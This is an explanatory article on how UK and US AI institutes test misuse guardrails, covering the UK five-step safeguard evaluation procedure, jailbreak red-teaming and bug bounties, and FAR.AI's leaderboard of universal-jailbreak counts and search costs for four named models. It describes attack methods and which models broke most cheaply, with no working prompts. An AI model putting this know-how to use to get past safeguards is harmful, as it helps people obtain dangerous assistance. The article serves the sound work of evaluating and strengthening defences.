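# Does AI Safety Have a Science Yet? How Government Institutes Measure AI Guardrails

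## What officials said, and the terms needed to judge it

AI guardrails are technical measures that stop people from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Developers of large AI models add them to their products, and since late 2023 government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have been working out how to test them. The institutes usually call guardrails "safeguards".

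On 10 December 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, told a Reuters conference in New York that policymakers could hardly recommend best practices for AI safety "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) reports two examples she gave. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its guardrails, can be easy. Digital watermarks, which flag an image as AI-generated, are still so easy to tamper with that authorities cannot write guidance for industry about them.

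Kelly's first example was about weak guardrails, but her main point was that nobody knew enough to list the ones that work. Policymakers could simply leave out a guardrail that everybody knew to be useless. In July 2024 she had already listed which safeguards are most effective among the open questions, in an interview that CSIS published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Days earlier, her institute had released draft guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse, with seven objectives and 21 practices. It was therefore already giving advice while its director considered the effectiveness of guardrails unknown. Two days after the Reuters conference, NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the institute, described the work of a consortium of outside companies and organisations that advised it. That work included "strengthening safeguards", in the form of an assessment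 of challenges and next steps.

### The institutes and their powers

Britain had already announced its AI Safety Institute when it hosted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris used the summit to announce an American one. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he recalls a very small staff living on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, because Congress never authorised or funded the institute. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had more secure support. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff.

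Both have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, which Reich took for mere rebranding. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said the center would stay within the agency. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That order presumably explains the center's newest name, which is the title of NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still common.

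Neither institute began with the power to compel developers to do anything. Kelly stressed to CSIS that her institute was not a regulator. Its access to unreleased models depended on voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Reich thought the companies benefited from this arrangement because they could say they were not judging their own work. The arrangement also worried the staff, who feared that the public would mistake a narrow test for an endorsement and kept repeating that "we are not a safety certification agency". Cooperation with CAISI is still voluntary under its present mandate, which is to make agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

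The American arrangements around that mandate, though, changed considerably in 2026. A June executive order set up a separate, classified assessment of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The government asks participating developers to hand over the models concerned for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority for leaving nobody outside to catch errors. The White House finished the framework in August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that labs may decline to take part.

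It is unclear how voluntary this is in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which in their view would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An earlier, more modest bill would establish CAISI in law. A House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

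CAISI's independence is also less certain than it was. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters because readers of CAISI's results need to know that nobody with a stake in them chose the tests.

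In November 2024 in San Francisco, ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kelly said three weeks later that its members were working toward interoperable safety tests, meaning that an institute in London could read the result of a test run in Tokyo as if it had run the test itself. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

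### Guardrails, jailbreaks and false alarms

To illustrate the terms with a harmless example, suppose a bookseller runs a chatbot that has access to the text of every detective novel in the shop, and whose only rule is never to reveal the murderer to a customer.

The bookseller can keep the chatbot from giving away endings in several ways. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines to name murderers. A classifier is a separate AI model that reads the customer's question, or the chatbot's draft answer, and blocks whatever it scores as a spoiler. With access controls, the shop keeps an unrestricted version for people who have a reason to use it, such as reviewers who have proved who they are. With account monitoring, staff or software review many conversations and close the account of a customer who has, for example, asked about the last chapters of forty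 books in a week. Refusal training and classifiers can stop an answer before the customer sees it, while monitoring may catch a customer only after a few answers have got through. Developers often combine several of these safeguards so that a customer who gets past one still faces another.

A jailbreak is any way of wording a request that gets the murderer's name despite all this. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works for most of the novels in the shop, although each study sets its own threshold for "most". If a jailbreak extracts the name for 30 novels out of 100, its attack success rate is 30%. The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer gives the murderer away. Two graders can disagree about an answer like "Keep an eye on the butler."

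Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to break it. The bookseller, for example, would pay skilled readers to try to get names out of the chatbot. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote under its earlier name, describes two versions. Testers either work through the steps of a scenario fixed in advance, or start with a broad goal and see how far the model helps them get. The term also covers much looser practice. Reich complained of "preposterously immature standards" in a field where each company makes up its own exercise, calls it red teaming and puts it on its website.

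Guardrails also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. For example, a customer asks who *wrote* the novel, and the classifier blocks the question because it contains "who" and the title. A chatbot that refused every question about books would never reveal the murderer's name, but no customer would use it. An attack success rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate, because a developer can usually improve one by letting the other get worse.

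### What a model can do, and whether its guardrails hold

Capability tests are easy to confuse with guardrail tests. A capability test measures whether the chatbot can identify the murderer, while a guardrail test measures whether a customer can get it to reveal who the murderer is. A chatbot that has no information about the novel will pass every guardrail test, so its results won't show the bookseller whether the guardrail works.

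UK AISI's list of priorities separates misuse, meaning how far a model could help somebody cause harm, from safeguards, meaning how well the safety components withstand attempts to get round them. Evaluators need special access to tell them apart. The institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, which lacks the training to refuse, alongside the version the public will use, and for the ability to switch guardrails on and off. An evaluator can then give both versions the same request. If the unrestricted model gives a dangerous answer and the public one does not, the guardrail had some effect. If neither can answer, the guardrail had no dangerous answer to block.

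Both kinds of test use jailbreaks, which adds to the confusion. A capability test uses them to find out what the model can do without its guardrails. UK AISI lists jailbreaking among its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, along with better prompts and extra training. In a guardrail test, testers measure how much effort the jailbreak takes.

Neither test measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the AI and others with, for example, an internet search, and researchers compare the results. These studies are slow and need great care, so UK AISI reserves them for its most intensive tier of testing, which can take several weeks. Its automated tests take a few days. To justify a release, a developer can use all this evidence to write a safety case, which is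 a structured argument that the risk of the deployment is acceptably low.

### What a science of measurement needs

A thermometer reading is useful because people agree on what temperature is, measure it in degrees, know roughly how far off the instrument may be, can repeat the reading with another thermometer, and have good reason to link a high reading with illness. Readers can judge a guardrail score by the same five criteria: a defined quantity, a common unit, a stated error, results that another team can reproduce, and evidence that the number tracks real harm.

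The *defined quantity* is harder to supply than it looks, because the strength of a guardrail might mean the share of attacks it stops, the hours an expert needs to get past it, or the damage somebody could do with what gets through. These measures can rank two guardrails in opposite orders. For example, an expert might need only an hour to get past a guardrail that stops 99% of clumsy attacks, but a month to get past one that stops fewer of them.

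Two results can be compared only if they share a *common unit*. Attack success rates do not share one if one study tested easy requests and another tested hard ones, even though both report percentages. Counts of universal jailbreaks also differ in unit if one study requires a jailbreak to succeed on half the requests and another requires success on nearly all. Interoperable tests, the network's first ambition, are meant to supply a common unit.

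A *stated error* is an estimate of how far off a number may be. If the bookseller's 100 books, 30 of them novels, were a random sample of a very large stock, the true share of novels lies between about 21% and 39%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the jailbreak had failed on all 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. These ranges account only for chance in sampling, not for graders who disagree or, more seriously, attackers cleverer than the testers. When a red team finds no way through in a week, the result describes what that team could do in that week, and there is no simple formula for getting from there to the conclusion that no way through exists. NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluators get sounder statistics when they adopt an explicit model for analysing their results.

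*Reproducible results* are hard to get, partly because of secrecy. Chemists publish their methods so that others can repeat them, but an evaluator who publishes a working jailbreak lets anyone use it. UK AISI also acknowledges that red teaming takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. And developers change their guardrails, often in response to the test, so a second team may be measuring different guardrails from the first.

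The *link to real harm* is probably the most difficult to establish. If every murderer's name is already on the internet, a chatbot that leaks them all does little extra damage to the bookseller's trade, whatever its score. Evaluators cannot check the link directly in dangerous cases, because that would mean helping somebody do the dangerous thing. UK AISI uses safer proxy tasks, which it says it must then validate with experts in the field. It ties these tasks to risk models, step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to an actual injury or attack, and argues that nobody can turn test results into risk assessments without them.

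### Whether the official view has moved

Like Kelly, UK AISI was cautious in 2024. In *Early lessons*, it judged the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. It still valued outside tests as a way to check companies' claims and encourage better guardrails, and on its first anniversary it called for bringing measurement into arguments about AI safety.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the international network had agreed by February 2026. They include stating what a test is for before it begins, reporting methods so that others can in principle repeat the work, and giving estimates of uncertainty. These three correspond to three of the five requirements above. Evaluators should also check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and write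 headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. These are good habits that most scientists would take for granted, and agreeing that evaluators should estimate error still falls short of agreeing on how to calculate it.

The members' list of open questions is more informative. They had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models at all, though UK AISI had called such models indispensable, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them. The second gap is serious for guardrails because classifiers, access controls and account monitoring all sit outside the model. In NIST (2026), the American center called the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and said it was reached in discussions of automated evaluations. Guardrails come up only once in its eight points, in a remark that they may work differently across languages and cultures.

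The network completed its first best-practice document in mid-2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's abilities. Most of that concerns what models can do. Members also took up some of the questions left over from February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic settings. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive details such as what evaluators learn about jailbreaks. The exception is sensible, but it will make guardrail tests harder for outsiders to repeat than most other AI evaluations.

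Officials in 2026 claimed more than Kelly did, but about something slightly different. They had begun to agree on how to run and report an evaluation. Neither of the network's two statements identifies which guardrails work, and neither does UK AISI's five-step procedure, which describes how to test one.

Some of the evidence in the United States has also become harder to see. The standard for the NSA's cyber assessment is classified, and in September the White House had still not released the wider testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A November Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described CAISI as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. But the center has released draft guidance for measuring uplift,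 on which NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

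## The UK institute's five-step procedure for testing a guardrail

On 4 February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a voluntary procedure for developers who want to test the guardrails on their own models. Each of its five principles is a step. The developer states what its guardrails must achieve, describes them, documents evidence that they work, plans to test them again after release, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute also released an optional template, a short list of questions for the developer to answer along the way.

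The institute had already tested guardrails itself, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it consulted developers while writing. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute post that introduced the paper, says the aim is for developers to run these tests and present the results in similar ways.

### Turning a rule into a requirement

In the first step, the developer turns a rule in its usage policy into a requirement for its guardrails. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a policy that forbids customers to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. That rule restricts customers but requires nothing of the guardrails, so the developer rewrites it to say that its guardrails "must prevent users from being able to" carry out such attacks. The institute says the developer should ideally also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions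 it is making.

Without those additions, the requirement is too vague to test. "Users" could mean a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and a guardrail that stops the teenager may not slow the intelligence service. "Malicious" is also vague, because a company checking its own network for weaknesses may ask a model the same questions as someone planning to break in.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might narrow the scope of its test. The team, which includes three people from the institute, takes an imaginary developer through all five steps. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They also advise going from a broad category, such as cyber offence, to a specific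 route to harm, such as writing a computer virus.

The developer with the rule against cyber attacks might now write that a novice working alone, with less than $30,000 and a month to spend, must not be able to get the model's help writing a working virus. It could add that the attacker has an ordinary account, no friends inside the company, and access to any jailbreak that others have posted or put up for sale. It would also assume that the attacker has not stolen the model, since the *Principles* do not cover security against theft.

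Experts on the threat have to write the requests that testers will try. A virus can do damage in too many ways for any list to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the guardrails, for example because they closely resemble innocent programming. If testers fail on those, they would probably fail on the rest, though the developer still has to justify this inference with experiments or expert judgement.

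The institute assigns no outside checker to this step. The experts who write the requests are well placed to notice a poorly defined requirement, but the developer chooses them. A developer that skips the step can wait until it has seen the results to decide what its guardrails were meant to do, then announce that they succeeded. Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) find a related fault in academic work in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, arguing that researchers should prioritize testing against clear product safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles, and should study what real attackers might do.

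### Listing the guardrails

In the second step the developer lists and describes the guardrails it plans to use. The institute distinguishes three types:

- *System safeguards* stop people who can already use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it.
- *Access safeguards* keep attackers from using the system at all.
- *Maintenance safeguards* keep system and access safeguards effective over time.

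The bookseller's spoiler classifier is a system safeguard. Closing the account of the customer who asked about the last chapters of forty books is an access safeguard. Having an employee read the forums where customers swap jailbreaks and update the classifier accordingly is a maintenance safeguard.

For its virus requirement, the developer could use the guardrails that Clymer and colleagues describe, most of which fit these types easily. The system safeguards are refusal training and two classifiers, one that screens requests and one that checks each request together with its answer. To control access, the developer verifies customers' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. To maintain the safeguards, it pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to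 what a novice might pay. It adds the jailbreaks it finds to the training data for the model and both classifiers, and updates all three every 24 hours.

Such a list can look stronger than it is. The developer bans people for requests that a classifier has flagged, so a jailbreak that the classifiers miss also gets past the bans, and perhaps past the daily update, unless somebody reports it.

Outsiders may see only part of the plan, because the institute accepts that a developer need not share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved. This is reasonable, but reviewers cannot ask whether a guardrail was tested if they don't know it exists. Without any plan, testers might examine only the model and overlook the classifiers and bans that customers will encounter along with it. Knight and colleagues likewise want red teaming to move from models to whole systems.

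### Gathering the evidence

In the third and most laborious step, the developer collects and documents evidence that the guardrails are effective. The AI Security Institute gives red teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks as examples. It considers third parties important to this step, whether they gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's.

A *fixed dataset* is a list of harmful requests that the developer runs through its system, counting how many get a harmful answer. This takes few resources, and the developer can repeat it after every update to check whether something has broken. The requests need to represent what attackers would ask. Even a good list has a serious weakness, because its requests aren't adapted after a refusal.

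*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. One guardrail in its experiments was a prompt that primes the model to refuse. Plain harmful requests succeeded against it 3% of the time. An automated adversary that searched for better wordings succeeded 75% of the time, in 300 attempts, and did about equally well (74%) against the same model with no guardrail. A developer who tested only plain requests would have reported an excellent score for a guardrail that did not hinder this adversary. A separate guard model, a classifier, cut the adversary's success rate to 3%.

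*Automated attacks* of this sort are therefore much more demanding, and a developer can run thousands of them without hiring anyone. Their results depend on how good the attacking program is. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Red teaming* by people is slower and more expensive than using programs, but people can invent approaches that no program has yet. Most of the detailed good practice is about human testers. Clymer and colleagues took many of their recommendations from this step of the *Principles*. Those recommendations cover who the testers are, what motivates them and what they may use.

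The developer should hire testers who have a record of getting past guardrails and who differ enough to try different approaches. It should not hire anyone who owns shares in the company, since a tester who succeeds might delay a profitable release. Because testers can also get bored, Clymer and colleagues would pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest.

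Testers should have everything the attacker would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and whatever the developer has told the public about its guardrails. They may word requests however they like and begin with the easiest. A real attacker would have less choice, because somebody writing a virus needs particular pieces in a particular order. Clymer and colleagues accept this difference because it makes the guardrails look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger. They also warn against training the guardrails on the testers' attempts, beyond the routine updates they would receive in service, because this would make them better at stopping those testers but not necessarily anyone else.

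The requirement also affects how long the testing should last. Three days of red teaming is too short to test the guardrails against an attacker who has a month.

In a *bug bounty*, the developer invites the public to look for jailbreaks and pays for those that work. This brings in a greater variety of people than any company could hire, and in the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, they are paid only if they succeed. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, worked with UK AISI on suggested principles for such programmes. Professional Security reported that they drew on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* says the two bodies hoped that bounties would help keep guardrails fit for purpose after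 release. A bounty that attracts no reports is hard to interpret, because the guardrails may be strong, the prize may be too small, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and sold it elsewhere.

*Third-party review* can improve any of this evidence, because outsiders have less reason to want a test to find nothing and may also find more problems. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

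Whichever evidence the developer collects, the institute lets it test its guardrails one at a time or all together. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, testing a guardrail alone shows more precisely where a weakness lies, while testing the combination gives a better picture of real use and can reveal faults that appear only when components that work well separately are combined.

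Some guardrails are hard to test together. For example, if the developer keeps banning its red team, the testers spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose letting the testers continue, telling them each time they do something that would have got them banned, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A second team sets the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks, with experts estimating the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

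Running the updates only once a day would make them look less useful in the test than they are, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request on the list before the next update. A real novice, who also has other work to do, might benefit from only about three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues would therefore run the update after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

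For the virus requirement, a developer might test the guardrail with a fixed list of 50 requests after each update, run an automated attack every week, and have ten outsiders red-team it for a month before release. A developer that skipped this step entirely would be relying on its plan alone.

### Planning to test again

A guardrail can become weaker after release even if nobody changes it. Far more people can look for jailbreaks than the developer could hire, and someone who finds a universal one may share it with people who would never have found it themselves. In the fourth step, the developer therefore writes a plan for regularly reassessing its guardrails and adopting better tests as they appear. It may also need to test between the regular dates. In 2024 the AI Security Institute included new ways of getting around safeguards among the outside developments that could warrant new tests.

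Clymer and colleagues go further by recommending continuous testing. Under their plan, a red team keeps working for months after release, watches the internet for new jailbreaks and has a budget to buy any that a novice could buy. If the results suggest that the risk will soon exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to repair the guardrails or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues admit that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. It may suit harms that take a novice several months to prepare, but it is probably too long for a virus, which someone with a universal jailbreak might finish in days. They leave such fast threats as an open question. The developer with the virus requirement would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps one day, and should write down who is allowed to restrict the model at weekends.

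Outside reviewers can read this plan alongside the evidence before release, but it is harder for them to check that the developer follows it, because their review is over by the time the model is on sale. Without a plan, the evidence from before release goes out of date, and the developer may learn of a new jailbreak from news reports.

### Deciding whether it is enough

In the last step, the developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification that its guardrails meet the requirement and will continue to do so. Clymer and colleagues write theirs as a safety case. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing the justification to relevant third parties for criticism, and in publishing it, possibly with parts removed. Without this document, the developer would have test results but no stated argument for releasing the model that critics could examine.

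Two developers could follow the procedure, get the same result, and make opposite decisions. Suppose the ten testers have spent their month on the virus requests, and the best of them got useful answers to 4 of the 50. One developer might release the model, reasoning that four fragments do not make a working virus. Another might hold it back because four is more than it expected and next month's testers could be better.

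The institute's post doesn't set a score that a guardrail must reach to pass. It doesn't specify a unit of measurement either, so one company can report the share of requests that got through while another reports the hours its testers needed. It also sets no minimum effort, so red teaming can mean ten people working for a month or two people working for an afternoon. None of the five steps, as the post describes them, includes a false positive rate, so refusing every question about programming would not lower a model's result.

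The institute says that safeguards and the ways of evaluating them are "rapidly evolving", and it expects to update its documents as the field advances. This is a good reason not to set a fixed pass mark. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. If the institute had required guardrails to withstand an hour of expert effort, the test would soon have been too easy for the better developers.

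The same reason is less convincing for units and effort. The institute could ask every developer to report how many people tested its guardrails, how long they spent and how much experience they had. Those figures would remain useful even as guardrails improved. The current procedure gives developers the same questions, but readers will often be unable to compare the answers.

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presented the example by Clymer and colleagues as a response to a challenge the *Principles* had left open, how to make the results of such tests useful for decisions. The example's unit is the time a tester spends getting past the guardrails for each request that succeeds. Clymer and colleagues describe their approach as only one possible path. By mid-November 2026 the institute had listed no revised version of the *Principles* among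 its posts, although in October it had published its views on technical best practice for AI developers more generally.

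## Measuring how hard a guardrail is to break

The UK procedure lets developers choose the unit, and testers have used five. The first is the attack success rate. The second is the chance of a break per attempt, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, averaged over many jailbreaks and requests. The third is the number of universal jailbreaks a tester finds in a fixed collection of attacks. The last two are expert hours, the time a skilled red teamer needs to find one universal jailbreak, and dollars, the amount an attacker would have to spend to find one.

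A success rate measures how well an attack works once somebody has it, but not how many hours or dollars it takes to find a good one. If a guardrail completely stops 999 of 1,000 jailbreaks but the last one works on every request, the average success rate is 0.1%, yet anybody who finds that one can get whatever they ask for.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates are easiest to interpret at the extremes. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026), so the guardrails did almost nothing to stop them.

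Rates in the middle depend heavily on what the testers tried. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-turn tests, in which the attacker sends one message, with multi-turn tests, in which the attacker carries on a conversation, on 15 models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% of the time in conversation. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but against Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by almost 35 percentage points. Readers therefore can't get a multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-turn rate by a fixed factor.

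Success rates are more useful for comparing two models on the same attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request that a model did not refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the success rates are 8.5% and 41%. Astra is clearly better at refusing these attacks, but whether 41% is alarming depends on how OpenAI chose them. If it collected jailbreaks that had already worked on Sol, Sol's rate would be high even if its guardrails worked well against other attacks.

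### FAR.AI's test of four models

Comparing companies requires running the same attacks on all of their models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI in July 2026, reports such a test of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that hardly anyone would make for an innocent reason, and two specialists reviewed each of these. The other half stated a harmful aim openly. Without a jailbreak, all four models refused nearly all of the requests. The system around Claude Fable 5 blocked every one before the model wrote anything. Because all 360 requests were harmful, the test could not measure how often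 the same system would block harmless ones.

The team made its attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500 using their knowledge of what tends to work, without tailoring them to any one model or domain.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The team saved money by discarding weak attacks early, judging each attack separately for every model and domain:

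1. It tried the attack on 8 of the domain's requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attack counted toward a model's total if it passed in at least one domain. FAR.AI uses the same attacks to test models against its Minimal Standard, which it wants every leading model to meet.

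| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of each one found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's advantage was larger in percentage terms than in raw counts, because the expert had only half as many attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% share for random attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 26. The number of universal jailbreaks found therefore depends partly on who looks for them.

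Expertise made much less difference to which models and domains looked weak. Across the ten combinations of a domain with Grok or Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. This suggests that a developer could find out where its guardrails are weakest without hiring an expert.

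The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, and the expert found none for biology in Grok 4.5 either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, misleadingly says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the full results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

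### What 63 successes show, and what none shows

The 1,000 random attacks are a small sample from more than 100 million. Another sample would have produced a slightly different count, so Timm and colleagues give each result a 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true share of successful attacks in the whole collection. For *x* successes in *n* tries, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

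[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

For Grok 4.5, *x* is 63 and *n* is 1,000, so p is 0.063. The term z²/(2n) is 0.0019 and the square root is 0.0077, which makes the top line 0.0649 ± 0.0152. Dividing by 1.0038 gives a range from about 5.0% to 8.0%. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 successes, gives 1.1% to 2.8%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain why Grok did worse.

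The Wilson formula is especially useful when no attack in a test succeeds. If 0 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it gives a range from 0% to about 0.4%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a range of 0% to 0%, as if 1,000 failures proved that every other attack would fail too.

In a collection of 100 million attacks, an upper limit of 0.4% is about 400,000 attacks. FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks among combinations of the building blocks that the team used. It is also compatible with there being none, and a thousand random draws cannot show which is true.

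The formula assumes that the tries are a random sample, which the expert's attacks were not. It would turn 385 successes in 500 tries into a range of 73% to 80%, but there is no larger set of "attacks that this red teamer would assemble" that the range could sensibly describe. The expert's failure to break the two strongest models is useful evidence, but the formula can't turn it into a percentage.

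The interval also leaves out any attack the team did not include. FAR.AI used only attacks whose wording is fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues consider adaptive attacks particularly effective against the best-defended models, but excluded them because they cost too much to run on this scale. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

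The procedure itself also misses some successful attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the opening test on 8 requests, and the automated graders missed some harmful answers. These errors are too small to explain why one model scored zero and another 385, but they could hide a few successes.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attacks matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in cyber or any other area, yet Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber set. Both results can be right. OpenAI may have used harder attacks, and its figure seems to describe the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI also had to get past the classifiers around the model. An attack can also succeed often without reaching the 75% threshold.

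### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculates dollar costs in two ways. The simpler one divides the amount spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found, which gives the $58 and $278 in the table. Multiplying those figures by the number of jailbreaks gives a total cost for the random search of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This average is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, not 63. It also counts 63 small variations on one idea as 63 separate discoveries, although an attacker searching at random would find 63 different ideas sooner than 63 variations on one.

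Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected spending of one careful attacker who tries the attacks in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least 4. Each remaining candidate must then pass a longer test on 103 requests. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of requests for which the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%.

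The expected cost is then the product of four numbers:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

- The *price per query* comes from the length of the messages and what the company charges developers to use its model.
- The *queries per candidate* are 8 plus another 95 for each candidate that survives the short test. If one in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5.
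- The *candidates tried* are the size of the collection divided by the number of attacks in it that should pass both tests. If 50 in 1,000 should pass, the attacker will try about 20.
- The *correction for near-copies* is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common, and rises as they share more building blocks.

If each query costs 10 cents and the correction is 2, these invented figures give $0.10 × 17.5 × 20 × 2 = $70.

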